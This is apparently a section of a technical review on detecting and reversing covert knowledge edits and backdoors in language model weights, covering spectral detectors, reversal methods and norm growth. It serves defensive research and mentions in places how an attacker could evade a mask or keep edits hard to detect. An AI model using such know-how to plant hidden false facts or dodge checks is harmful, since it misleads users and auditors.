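In the experiments, all 600 training matrices were made by editing the original W. The first version of the paper explicitly assumes that the examiner has the original model, including W. The later version concludes that tracing an edit is feasible without the original weights. This is true when reading a suspect matrix, but it omits that the reader's training depended on W.

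An examiner who could repeat the training in the same way would have the base matrix and could subtract it from the edited one. That would reveal the edited layer with much less work, and KSTER could then search for the subject. EditScope would still be useful for naming the object without lists of candidate subjects and prompts, but it would no longer be needed to work around the missing base model.

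If the publisher made only a ROME edit, the examiner has every matrix of the base model except the one that was edited. The suspect matrix would be a poor substitute for the clean one when generating training data. If the examiner added 600 known edits to it, one at a time, and trained on the results, every example would also contain the unknown edit, each time with a different correct answer. The model would therefore learn to ignore the edit the examiner wants to find. The relation classifier would have the same problem, because PCA would subtract the unknown edit along with everything else the examples share.

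A better substitute might be the suspect matrix with its largest components removed, since removing them often eliminates most of an edit's effect. The examiner could add the training edits to this cleaned matrix, then apply the trained model to the original suspect matrix. The examiner could also train on a closely related model. Either approach would make EditScope a real single-checkpoint method, but we can't infer from the published accuracies how well it would work, because the training and test matrices in those experiments shared exactly the same W.

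Holmov and colleagues suggest that the structure shared by different edits could help with detection. Their mask disrupts most unseen ROME and MEMIT edits, and applying it during editing lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%. A detector could look for unusual values at the positions the mask selects. But learning the mask also took thousands of edits to a known matrix, so this detector would face the same problem.

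### Other spectral detectors

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 look for tampering using only the weights, but most of them rely on a weight difference. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five spectral statistics for each of four attention matrices and feeds the resulting twenty numbers to a logistic regression. The classifier separated poisoned LoRA adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy in three model families. *Z-PEFT* (2026) describes a similar detector based on the singular values of each attention head's update. Neither detector needs to run the model, but both use the weight difference that a separate LoRA adapter provides, which isn't available separately in a merged or edited checkpoint.

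The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can examine a full checkpoint with or without a clean reference. Without one, it skips its spectral analysis and relies on probing the model's behaviour.

The monitor from Zhong and Raghunathan also takes its directions from a weight difference. Directions taken from the fine-tuned weights alone would probably reflect the model's own large components rather than those of a backdoor.

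WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analysing neural networks, includes a test that needs no base model. As *SETOL* (2025) explains, the tool randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern across rows and columns, and checks whether a singular value still exceeds the range expected from noise. If one does, the matrix contains unusually large entries. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses this test to find signs of overfitting.

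The shuffle test will probably miss most ROME edits. In GPT2-XL, an edit with a singular value of 160σ changes a typical entry by only 160σ/√(1600 · 6400), or 0.05σ. The edit is visible because its entries form a pattern, which shuffling removes. The test could still catch an edit that made a few entries very large, such as one inflated by the bug in the original ROME code.

Language models can sometimes spot a tampered model. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models read the weights of small language models as plain text and tried to pick out a poisoned one without running code. One of them, Astra, succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoning took place throughout training, and in seven of ten when it came from later fine-tuning. The frontier models could often tell which model was suspicious but not what was wrong with it. A knowledge edit is closer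 to the harder, fine-tuning case because it also comes after training, and it changes much less of the network.

These experiments concern backdoors, poisoning and overfitting, not ROME or MEMIT edits, so the evidence that knowledge edits can be detected in the weights without the base model still comes mainly from Youssef and colleagues. An examiner who already suspects a particular fact can also use the method of Baser and colleagues, which tests facts one prompt at a time using only the released model. Its F1 score, which balances missed edits against false alarms, is 84%.

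### False alarms

Youssef and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for any of their tests. For row similarity, they compare many edited matrices with the unedited ones in the same model. This shows that the averages differ, but not how often a model that was only fine-tuned would look edited. Similarity also varies widely among edits. For the twin-city edits in GPT2-XL, the mean was 0.0179 with a standard deviation of 0.0165, so some of those edits may have raised it only slightly.

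EditScope and the relation classifier were trained and tested only on edited matrices, and neither has an option for "unedited". Given a clean matrix, the relation classifier would still output a relation and EditScope a word. An examiner might use the confidence of the output to judge whether there was an edit, but would first need to know how confident EditScope is on clean models. For now, both methods are better suited to identifying the content of an edit than to detecting whether there is one.

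This calibration matters even for detectors that use a base model. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two of six clean models. After the weight differences were rescaled to a common size, it flagged neither and still caught every backdoor, although the threshold for Qwen was based on only one clean model. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) looks for models whose refusals have been removed, and its weight-based signal flagged too many harmless low-rank edits.

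Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem when an examiner screens many models. According to Baser and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 395,000 open-weight text-generation checkpoints in August 2026. If nearly all of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would flag almost 4,000 of them.

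## Reversing edits by removing parts of the edited matrix

An examiner can sometimes undo an edit without knowing its content by deleting part of the edited matrix. If the model then gives its original answer, the deletion has repaired the model and suggests where the edit is. Researchers have tried deleting whole SVD components, shrinking entries within components, and zeroing individual weights.

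### Dropping the largest components

The bottom-rank approximation from Youssef and colleagues, which drops the k largest SVD components of the edited matrix W′, involves no training. If the columns of U are the output directions of the dropped components, the new matrix is

W″ = W′ − UUᵀW′

The layer therefore stops writing to the residual stream along k directions and otherwise works as before. For the edited subject, this removes whatever part of the planted value lies along those directions. It also removes, for every input, what the layer learned to write along them during training.

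In the first section's 2×2 example, dropping the larger component of the edited matrix leaves rows of roughly (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.2, −0.3). These are far from the original (2, 1) and (1, 2) because dropping one component removes half of the total. The method is practical only because real matrices have many more components. The matrix in GPT2-XL has 1,600, so removing a dozen does far less damage.

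Youssef and colleagues tried this on 310 single ROME edits per model, with k up to 15. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the unedited model's:

| Model | Reversed, k = 1 | Reversed, k = 5 | Best result | Planted answer survives at best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 91.3% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 77.4% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 66.8% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% |
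| Qwen2.5 | 31.9% | 56.8% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% |

These results fit the similarities between the true update and the components of the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, where the largest component had a similarity of 0.98 to the update, removing that component alone is nearly enough to reverse the edits. The similarities describe the output side of the update, which is the residual r. Because singular vectors are orthogonal, the squared similarities add up to the share of r's squared length that the components hold. The published means and standard deviations imply that the top two components in GPT-J hold about 89% of it. In Llama 3, where the largest component had a similarity of only 0.20, the top four hold about 62% and the top fifteen about 78%. Reversal rates in Llama 3 are close to these shares, at 61% for k = 4 and 80% for k = 15.

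The similarities in Llama 3 also vary a lot from edit to edit, with standard deviations about as large as the means. So a single component may well contain most of a given edit, but it could be the second largest in one case and the fourth in another, behind components from training.

The failures have different causes in different models. After reversal, Qwen2.5 often still gives the planted answer, so part of the edit must lie beyond the top fifteen components. GPT-J almost never gives the planted answer, but it doesn't recover a fifth of the original answers. The loss of trained components probably explains some of these cases, since dropping components from GPT-J's unedited matrix also changed some of its continuations. Other failures are near misses. For example, GPT2-XL originally called David Beckham a professional "soccer player" and after reversal called him a "footballer". The target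 is only what the model said before the edit, which may not have been true or even an answer. Asked for the country where the band The Evaporators was created, the unedited GPT2-XL continued with "the same name".

The side effects of reversal appear to be small. Youssef and colleagues compared edited and reversed versions of Llama 3 on six language-understanding tasks, with k = 15. The reversed models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less.

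The method works less well on editors that change several matrices. For single MEMIT edits, with components dropped from all five edited matrices, the best rates were 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral-7B. With 1,000 facts in one batch, these rates fell to 47% and 67%, and GPT-J reached 59%. Inserting the facts in ten batches of 100 made little difference. The choice of k can matter a lot. For MEND, the editor that uses an auxiliary network, dropping one component per matrix restored 71% of GPT-J's answers, but dropping a second lowered this to 11%, presumably because the model needed the second component.

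An examiner without the base model can't measure which k works best. For ROME this hardly matters, since k = 15 came within two percentage points of the best result in all four models. For large MEMIT batches, the best k ranged from 105 in GPT-J to 1,065 in Qwen2.5, so an examiner would have to guess. (AlphaEdit also requires dropping hundreds or thousands of components.)

### Removing some edits and keeping others

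Dropping components removes legitimate corrections along with planted falsehoods. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* tries to avoid this by shrinking individual entries of the components' singular vectors. The method takes the 256 or 512 largest components and multiplies every entry of their singular vectors by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1. Shrinking an entry on the output side makes the component write less to one dimension of the residual stream, and shrinking one on the input side makes it respond less to one inner unit of the MLP. The method then rescales each vector to its original length.

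For each edit to be removed, the examiner supplies a reworded prompt that gives the subject and relation, but doesn't need the planted answer or the original one. Since the base model is missing, the method uses a bottom-rank approximation of the suspect model as a rough substitute. It trains the gates so that the model's next-token probabilities on the chosen prompts match those of this substitute. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last token of the subject, where the editor placed its key. Much of the protection for other edits comes from this penalty. Without it, the share of other ROME edits that survived in GPT2-XL fell from 74% to 23%. For MEMIT, the method treats one layer at a time, starting with the highest.

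In the main experiment, each model contained 100 edits and the method had to reverse 50 of them. The table gives results for CounterFact, averaged over two runs. For the targeted edits, it shows how often the model agreed with the original model before and after treatment. For the others, it shows how often the answer stayed the same:

| Model | ROME, targeted | ROME, others kept | MEMIT, targeted | MEMIT, others kept |
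|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21% → 96% | 74% | 47% → 82% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 31% → 81% | 89% | 35% → 40% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% → 84% | 90% | 24% → 62% | 70% |
| Llama 3 | 28% → 76% | 84% | 21% → 59% | 55% |

The starting values are well above zero because some edits didn't carry over to the reworded prompts. For MEMIT in GPT-J, the method therefore achieved almost nothing, and it changed 42% of the answers it was supposed to leave alone. On zsRE, the same combination went from 18% to 98%, so the outcome depends on the facts as well as on the model and editor.

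The paper interprets its results as evidence that each edit occupies a small, separate part of the large components. However, in GPT2-XL about two million gates are trained on at most fifty prompts, which makes them so flexible that they could change the answers to those prompts even if the edits were thoroughly mixed.

The exact prompts that the editor used are a better test of the reversal, since the gates were not trained on them. For ROME edits from CounterFact, the original answer came back on 59% of these prompts in GPT2-XL, 49% in Mistral and 46% in Llama 3, up from 0% to 5% before treatment. On the rest, roughly half, the model still gave the edited answer or another answer that differed from the original. Gating only the input side did worse on these prompts. In Llama 3, it reversed 74% of edits on the reworded prompts but only 12% on the original ones.

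Someone who knows which fact to remove can also edit it back. The paper tested this by using AlphaEdit to insert the substitute model's answer. On CounterFact, this kept 85% to 94% of the other ROME edits, more than gating did in all three main models, and reversed about as many targeted edits in Mistral and Llama 3. It also reversed single facts very well, typically preserving 95% or more of the others. Gating had an advantage mainly when reversing fifty zsRE facts at once. In that case, gating kept 77% of the other ROME edits in GPT2-XL, compared with 47% for editing back.

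Both approaches get worse as edits accumulate. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL, gating reversed 79% of fifty CounterFact targets but preserved only 61% of the rest. In Llama 3 the figures were 30% and 28%.

Selective reversal requires the bad edits to be identified first. The paper leaves this to a separate detector and doesn't test what happens when the detector is wrong. If the detector flags an unedited fact, the gates will still push the model towards the substitute's answer, which may be worse than the model's original answer.

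### One mask for many edits

The mask from Holmov and colleagues deletes the same weights for every edit. For each training example, they put a differently edited matrix into the model and applied the shared mask to it. They trained the mask to make the original answer clearly more probable than the planted one, to delete at most about 10% of the weights, and to keep the model's output close to the original model's. Training the mask requires the original model and a set of training edits with known answers.

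The mask reversed 68% to 82% of unseen edits from the relations it had trained on. It also reversed 77% of ROME edits from ten new relations in GPT2-XL and 59% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. With MEMIT, masking only the last edited layer reversed most edits in a batch of 1,000. That layer's update has to supply whatever part of the intended change the earlier layers left out, which may explain why masking it works well.

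Only 18% of the weights that the mask deletes were among those that ROME had changed most. In GPT2-XL, the average change at the masked positions was a tenth of the average for the whole matrix, and in Llama 3.2 it was about a seventh. The mask concentrates on certain output dimensions, and in GPT2-XL it removes three-quarters of the weights that write to one of them. So the mask seems to work largely by deleting trained weights, which changes the layer's output in a way that happens to counteract the edit.

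Applying the mask as a precaution could damage a model that has not been edited. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, retrained the mask for MEMIT and four related editors, then applied the resulting masks to unedited models. GPT2-XL's accuracy on factual prompts fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. GPT-J's fell by four to seven percentage points, and Llama 3's by at most four.

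The mask can be a net benefit on badly damaged models. ROME edits raised GPT2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. One edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, and the mask lowered it to 55.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits need the masked weights in order to work, because ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38% when the mask stayed in place during editing. This is true of standard ROME, whose formula assumes that every entry of its update will take effect, but probably not of editing in general. An editor needs only some usable weights in each row of the matrix to produce a given value for one key, and even the most heavily masked row keeps a quarter of its weights. An attacker who knew about the mask could solve for an update that uses the remaining weights, so the mask is unlikely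 to prevent a determined attacker from editing the model.

### Is the old fact suppressed or overwritten?

Holmov and colleagues think that edits suppress the old fact, although ROME's designers intended to overwrite it. They wanted to explain why changing one layer is enough when models seem able to retrieve a fact through several pathways. They propose that later attention blocks let the edit's exaggerated signal drown out the other pathways. This would also explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

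A test of this idea measured how much each block's output raised a given answer's score. In GPT2-XL, the edited layer's contribution to the planted answer was 35 times larger than its normal contribution to the original one, and the contributions of later attention blocks also jumped. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, but attention contributions spiked in layers 19 to 21. The later MLP blocks behaved much the same for both answers. The mask removed the attention spikes in both models.

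The attention spikes don't show whether an edit erased the old fact, though. MLP blocks don't mix token positions, so an edit at the last subject token can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. Any successful edit would therefore show up in the later attention blocks, even if it had erased the old fact completely.

Holmov and colleagues also zeroed the largest weights of the edited matrix, without any training, and the results are better evidence that the old answer survives. With about 40% of the weights zeroed in GPT2-XL, or about 50% in Llama 3.2, the model preferred the original answer to the planted one in roughly 90% of cases. If the weights are close to normally distributed, zeroing the largest 40% removes about 87% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. The bottom-rank results are similar. For 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL, the best result, 81%, came from dropping 750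 of the 1,600 components in every edited matrix.

The original answers probably come from other layers once the edited layer stops overriding them, rather than from what remained of the edited matrices. If so, both sides are partly right. ROME does overwrite the layer's output for the subject, because its formula forces the matrix to return the new value in place of the old one, but that output was never the network's only source for the fact.

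A successful reversal therefore does not by itself establish where an edit is stored. If removing a single component restores 87% of the answers, as in GPT2-XL, that component almost certainly contains the edit. But if hundreds of components have to be removed, their removal may have weakened the whole layer enough for other layers to determine the answer.

Baser and colleagues recovered old answers without changing any weights. Their method, MEMENTO, learns sixteen artificial input vectors and places them in front of the prompt. They trained this prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods. On average, the edited model's top prediction with the prefix matched the unedited model's in 80% of cases. The match rate was 49% for a version made of ordinary text, which would work through a public interface.

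The prefix seems to work partly by changing the subject's key so that the edit has less effect on it. In models edited with MEMIT, the size of the edit's contribution, ‖ΔW k‖, fell by 64% to 87%. But it fell by about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough to recover a fact. The prefix also improved factual recall in unedited models, raising GPT-J's from 33% to between 52% and 62%. Some of the recovered answers may therefore reflect a general improvement in recall. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place in the model.

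### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | Needs the base model? | Needs to know | What it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-rank approximation | No | The edited layers | Every edit in those layers, good or bad |
| Gated singular vectors | No | The edited layers, and the subject and relation of each unwanted edit | The chosen edits, with some damage to others |
| Shared mask | Yes, for training | The edited layer, and 1,000 to 3,000 practice edits with their original answers | Most edits in the layer |
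| Learned prefix | Yes, for training | 1,000 practice edits with their original answers | Nothing permanently, but it brings out old answers while in use |

Bottom-rank approximation is the only one of these methods an examiner could apply to an unfamiliar checkpoint straight away, though the examiner would still have to find the edited layer or try the likely ones in turn. Gating uses the truncated model as its target, so it inherits that model's errors.

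An examiner who has the base model doesn't need the mask, since copying back the original matrix reverses the edit completely. Without the base model, it might be possible to train a mask on the suspect checkpoint. The examiner would add practice edits to the suspect matrix and train the mask to restore the checkpoint's earlier answers. This training would reward EditScope for ignoring the unknown edit, but it wouldn't reward the mask for doing so, as long as the practice facts don't include the edited one. If different edits are vulnerable at the same positions, a mask that removes the practice edits should often remove the unknown one too. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would probably work best on a checkpoint with only a few edits, where most of the answers used for training are still the original ones.

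## Weight norms and singular values after many edits

A single ROME edit can be undetectable in a matrix's singular values, but hundreds of sequential edits are usually detectable because each one tends to enlarge the matrix, and a larger matrix leads to larger edits. Eventually the edited layer stands out from its neighbours even without the base model for comparison, although the model may have stopped working by then.

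### What one edit does to the norm

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derived how each edit changes the squared Frobenius norm of W. The derivation is simplest when the key covariance C is the identity matrix, so that the update is ΔW = rkᵀ/‖k‖². Expanding the square gives

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖ΔW‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩

where ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For this update, the second term equals ‖r‖²/‖k‖² and the third equals 2 r·v_old/‖k‖², where v_old = Wk is the value before the edit. The new value is v_new = v_old + r, and its squared length is ‖v_old‖² + 2 r·v_old + ‖r‖². Therefore

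‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The direction of the new value, which determines what the model will answer, drops out, and only the lengths matter.

In the earlier example, W is the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1, 1) and the target value is (3, 0). The old value, (1, 1), has a squared length of 2, and the new one has a squared length of 9. Since ‖k‖² is 2, the squared norm of W should rise by (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5, from 2 to 5.5. The edited matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose squared entries add up to 5.5. A target of (1, 0), which is shorter than the old value, would have lowered the squared norm to 1.5.

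The same recursion holds for ROME's real update if we replace W with WC^½ and k with C^(−½)k. The quantity that grows is then ‖WC^½‖², the average squared length of the layer's output on ordinary text. In the ROME version of the example, with C = diag(4, 1), it rises from 5 to 10.6. An edit that installs a longer value therefore makes the layer's output longer on average, including on text unrelated to the edited subject.

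### Why the growth compounds

Nothing in the formula requires new values to be longer than old ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that in practice they are, and that the gap widens. During sequences of edits to Llama 3 and GPT-J, the lengths of the keys hardly changed, while the squared lengths of both the old and the new values rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖². The slope was steeper for the new values. If s_new and s_old are the two slopes, each edit multiplies the expected squared norm by about

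R = 1 + (s_new − s_old) / ‖k‖²

apart from a constant term. R is greater than 1, so the growth is exponential. Suppose that R is 1.005. A thousand edits that each added 0.5% of the *original* squared norm would multiply the norm by about 2.4, but with compounding they multiply it by 12.

The old values get longer because earlier edits also change the values of other subjects. In the example, a second subject with the key (1, 0) had the value (1, 0) before the first edit and has (2, −0.5) after it, which is about twice as long. The next edit starts from this longer value. The editor's corrections must be growing too, or the new values wouldn't grow faster than the old ones. A likely reason is that later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, so a correction has to be large relative to the stream to change the answer. MEMIT's limit on the correction doesn't prevent this, because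 the limit is a fraction of the hidden state's length and rises with it.

Two experiments support the idea of a feedback loop. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescaled every new value to a fixed length, MEMIT's overall score on CounterFact took about 1,500 single edits to Llama 3 to fall to 60, instead of 400. When they started with the edits that needed the longest vectors, MEMIT's score after 300 edits was 52 instead of 86, while starting with the shortest made almost no difference.

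The number of edits before collapse varies a good deal between models and editing methods. Without rescaling, AlphaEdit lasted for about 4,000 single edits to Llama 3. In GPT-J, MEMIT lasted for 1,600 edits and AlphaEdit for 17,000.

### Linear, logarithmic and constant bounds

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves upper bounds on the norm that look much less alarming. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for editors that ignore earlier edits, such as ROME and MEMIT applied repeatedly, and logarithmically for editors that add earlier edited keys to the set they try to protect, as AlphaEdit does. The paper also introduces a sequential editor with a constant bound, whose result after every step matches that of a single batch of all the edits so far.

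A matrix with one entry shows where the three rates come from. Let every key be 1, let the old knowledge count as one key of size 1, and let every residual be 1. An editor that ignores the past divides each residual by 2 (one for the old knowledge and one for the new key) and adds ½ every time. An editor that remembers its earlier keys divides the residual at edit t by t + 1, and these shrinking steps add up to roughly log t. The batch solution after t edits is t/(t + 1), which never exceeds 1. The total change to the weight is then:

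| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier edits | Equivalent to one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

The first two columns of the example assume that the target moves further away after every edit. The residual there is the distance from the *current* weight to the target, so it can stay at 1 only if the target keeps moving. With a fixed target, the first editor would close half of the remaining gap with each edit, and the weight would converge to the target. The batch-equivalent editor computes every residual from the original weight, so its target doesn't move.

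This condition also explains how one analysis can predict exponential growth and the other linear growth for the same editors. Liu, Liu and colleagues assume that no residual ever exceeds a fixed length. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured value lengths that grow with the weights, and the residuals can grow with them. If residuals grow in proportion to the norm of W, an editor that doesn't account for past edits can multiply that norm by a constant factor at each step, which turns the linear bound into an exponential one. By the same reasoning, the logarithmic bound becomes a power of t. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on keys and residuals can scale with the weights, and say this is why the explosive growth they saw near collapse doesn't contradict their theorem. The constant bound is more likely to hold, since its residuals come from the unedited model.

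The proofs of the logarithmic and constant bounds also assume that the edited keys eventually cover every direction. Keys in Llama 3 have 14,336 dimensions, so the 10,000 edits in the experiments can't cover them all. The bounds are better read as an explanation of the ranking than as a guarantee for sequences of this length.

### How large the growth is

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) inserted 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. The norms of the edited matrices rose with every update, growing more than tenfold in total under MEMIT and about twofold under AlphaEdit. The MLP matrices in the unedited layers before and after these stayed the same.

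Liu, Liu and colleagues report norms in Qwen3-8B edited with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the norm in layer 4 rose from 170 to 212, or 25%, the largest increase. It rose by 12% in layer 8 and by 4% to 7% in layers 5 to 7.

GPT-J can grow far more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked its layer 3 during 10,000 MEMIT edits:

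| Edits | Frobenius norm | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 688,000 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 1,370,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 1,750,000 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 2,290,000 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 2,510,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 3,920,000 |

The norm grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000, so its growth seems to be exponential only until the model collapses.

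Neither theory predicts the pattern in the last column. The Frobenius norm grew about 200-fold while the sum of absolute entries grew less than sixfold, which is possible only if most of the growth is in a small share of the entries. The ratio of the average absolute entry to the root-mean-square entry measures this concentration, with lower values meaning more of it. The ratio is about 0.80 for normally distributed weights and for the unedited matrix. It falls to 0.03 after 2,000 edits and 0.02 after 10,000, as low as if about 35,000 of the 67 million weights accounted for the whole norm.

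One possible cause is the factor C⁻¹ in the update, which magnifies a key's components in directions where ordinary keys are small. A rarely active inner unit of the MLP could therefore receive very large weights. A single edit usually changes almost every entry slightly, as explained in the first section, but a long sequence of edits can apparently leave a relatively small set of suspicious weights.

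As the norms grow, a few very long vectors can also dominate the residual stream. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured each block's share of the total vector length on Wikipedia text. The MLP in layer 8 of Llama 3 accounted for about 1% before editing, 7% after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. Under MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this dominance helps edits succeed by letting the edited layers override the rest of the model, and that it eventually ruins the model for the same reason.

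Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 ROME edits to GPT2-XL, the hidden states in the residual stream kept their usual length up to the edited layer but were about half as long as before at layer 40. The hidden states also moved to different regions of the space. Simple classifiers that could identify the original model's layers from their activations almost perfectly began to assign the edited model's activations to the wrong layers.

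### One large batch or a long sequence

A single large batch avoids the feedback because the editor computes all its targets before changing the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, but a model given 10,000 edits in one batch still worked. In Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent editor succeeded on 91% of 10,000 CounterFact edits. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000.

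Batches of intermediate size fall in between. In the experiments of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100 did little harm for the first ten batches, then destroyed the model over the next ten. This collapse came after more facts but far fewer updates than the one Liu, Zhu and colleagues observed at 400 single edits. The two papers define collapse differently, so the comparison is rough.

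The number of edited facts therefore doesn't reliably predict how easy the edits are to detect. Inserting 5,000 corrections in one batch may leave a weight matrix with a nearly normal norm, while inserting 500 one after another may make the norm an obvious outlier. An examiner who has the base model can find either kind of edit by subtracting the original weights, but sequential edits are much easier to detect when the base model is unavailable.

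The exact equivalence between a sequence of edits and a batch holds only when the updates to different layers don't affect one another. Standard MEMIT collects fresh keys after editing each layer, so the equivalence is approximate for MEMIT.

### The condition number and the leading directions

Another measure of the damage is the condition number, a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In the first section's 2×2 example, the edit raised it from 3 to about 16. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the condition number helps bound how far a stored key would have to shift for the edited matrix to return the same value as before. The higher the condition number, the more the next edit can disturb old associations.

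In tests of up to 200 single edits to Llama 2, the condition number rose sharply with all three editors. Nearly all of the change came from the largest singular value, since the smallest hardly changed. The condition number therefore gives an examiner little information beyond the largest singular value.

The accumulated updates account for this. The largest singular value of their sum was:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
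|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 |

If all the updates were at right angles to one another, the largest singular value of their sum would equal that of the biggest single update. It would grow in proportion to the number of updates if they were identical, as in Ma and colleagues' example of inserting the same president of the United States N times. Up to 100 edits, the growth lies between these extremes, so the updates must share some directions. MEMIT's 40-fold jump between 100 and 200 edits is too large to come only from overlap among updates of constant size, so the individual updates must also have grown, as expected from the feedback loop.

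As the edits come to dominate the matrix, they also replace its leading directions. In the 2×2 example, the edit changed the leading input direction from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, −0.46), and the cosine between the two is only 0.30. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the same process in Llama 3 over 2,000 MEMIT edits. The leading singular vectors turned gradually and ended nearly at right angles to the originals.

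Those directions are important to the model's performance. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest components, which together made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model retained about 63% of its performance on language-understanding tasks. Random changes of a fixed size also did much more harm along the leading directions than along the weak ones.

They regard the loss of these directions as a main cause of collapse, but the timing only partly supports this. Performance began to fall after about 1,000 edits, while the space that the leading components span stayed close to the original until about 1,500. The individual vectors were turning gradually throughout and may have contributed earlier, but the loss of the whole space probably didn't start the decline.

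An examiner can't measure the rotation without the original singular vectors. But the rotation suggests that the largest components of a badly overedited matrix come mostly from the edits, which is far from certain after a single edit.

### When a single edit breaks the model

The collapses after one ROME edit come instead from the mistake in the original code, which could bring the update's denominator close to zero. This makes the edit enormous even without feedback. In the 2×2 example of that mistake, the norm of W rises from 1.4 to 42, whereas a correct edit raises it to 2.1.

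These edits are the easiest to find in a single checkpoint. In the noise model for GPT2-XL from the section on single checkpoints, a planted term of 1,000σ has a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the largest SVD component, on both the input and output sides. An examiner could read C⁻¹k and the residual almost directly from the suspect matrix.

KSTER's search for the subject should also work in this case, even without the base model. Keys are computed before W is applied, so a ROME edit doesn't change the keys at its own layer. The examiner can therefore estimate C and compute every candidate's key by running the suspect model, even if the edits have badly degraded its output. The same applies to the lowest edited layer of a MEMIT model.

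Few people would knowingly publish a model in that state, so the case matters more for diagnosing failed edits than for catching an attacker.

### Comparing a layer with its neighbours

An examiner with one checkpoint can use the unedited layers as a substitute for the base model:

1. Compute the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value and the ratio of average absolute to root-mean-square entry for every MLP output matrix.
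2. Plot each measure against the layer number and look for one layer, or a short run of layers, that departs from the trend.
3. Run ordinary text through the model and do the same for the average length of each MLP block's output.

The comparison has to include more than the adjacent layers, because MEMIT changes five or six consecutive layers and one in the middle may look much like its neighbors. A rise at layer 4 and a drop after layer 8 would be stronger evidence of an edit than any single value.

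Ordinary fine-tuning shouldn't produce such a step. Gupta, Fang and colleagues examined versions of Llama 2 after continued pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA, and in each case the norms rose in all the updated matrices together. Fine-tuning can also change the weights' size very little. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured the sum of absolute entries in GPT2-XL. Sequential edits raised it by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27% in the layers they checked.

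The number of edits needed to trigger the test depends on their size. GPT2-XL's matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 3,200σ, where σ is the typical size of a weight. Suppose each ROME edit has a singular value of 160σ and is orthogonal to W and to the other edits. One edit then raises the norm by about 0.1%, and about 40 edits raise it by 5%. With the low-end estimate for GPT-J, a singular value of 64σ per edit, a 5% rise takes about 1,700 edits. Feedback and shared directions would lower both edit counts.

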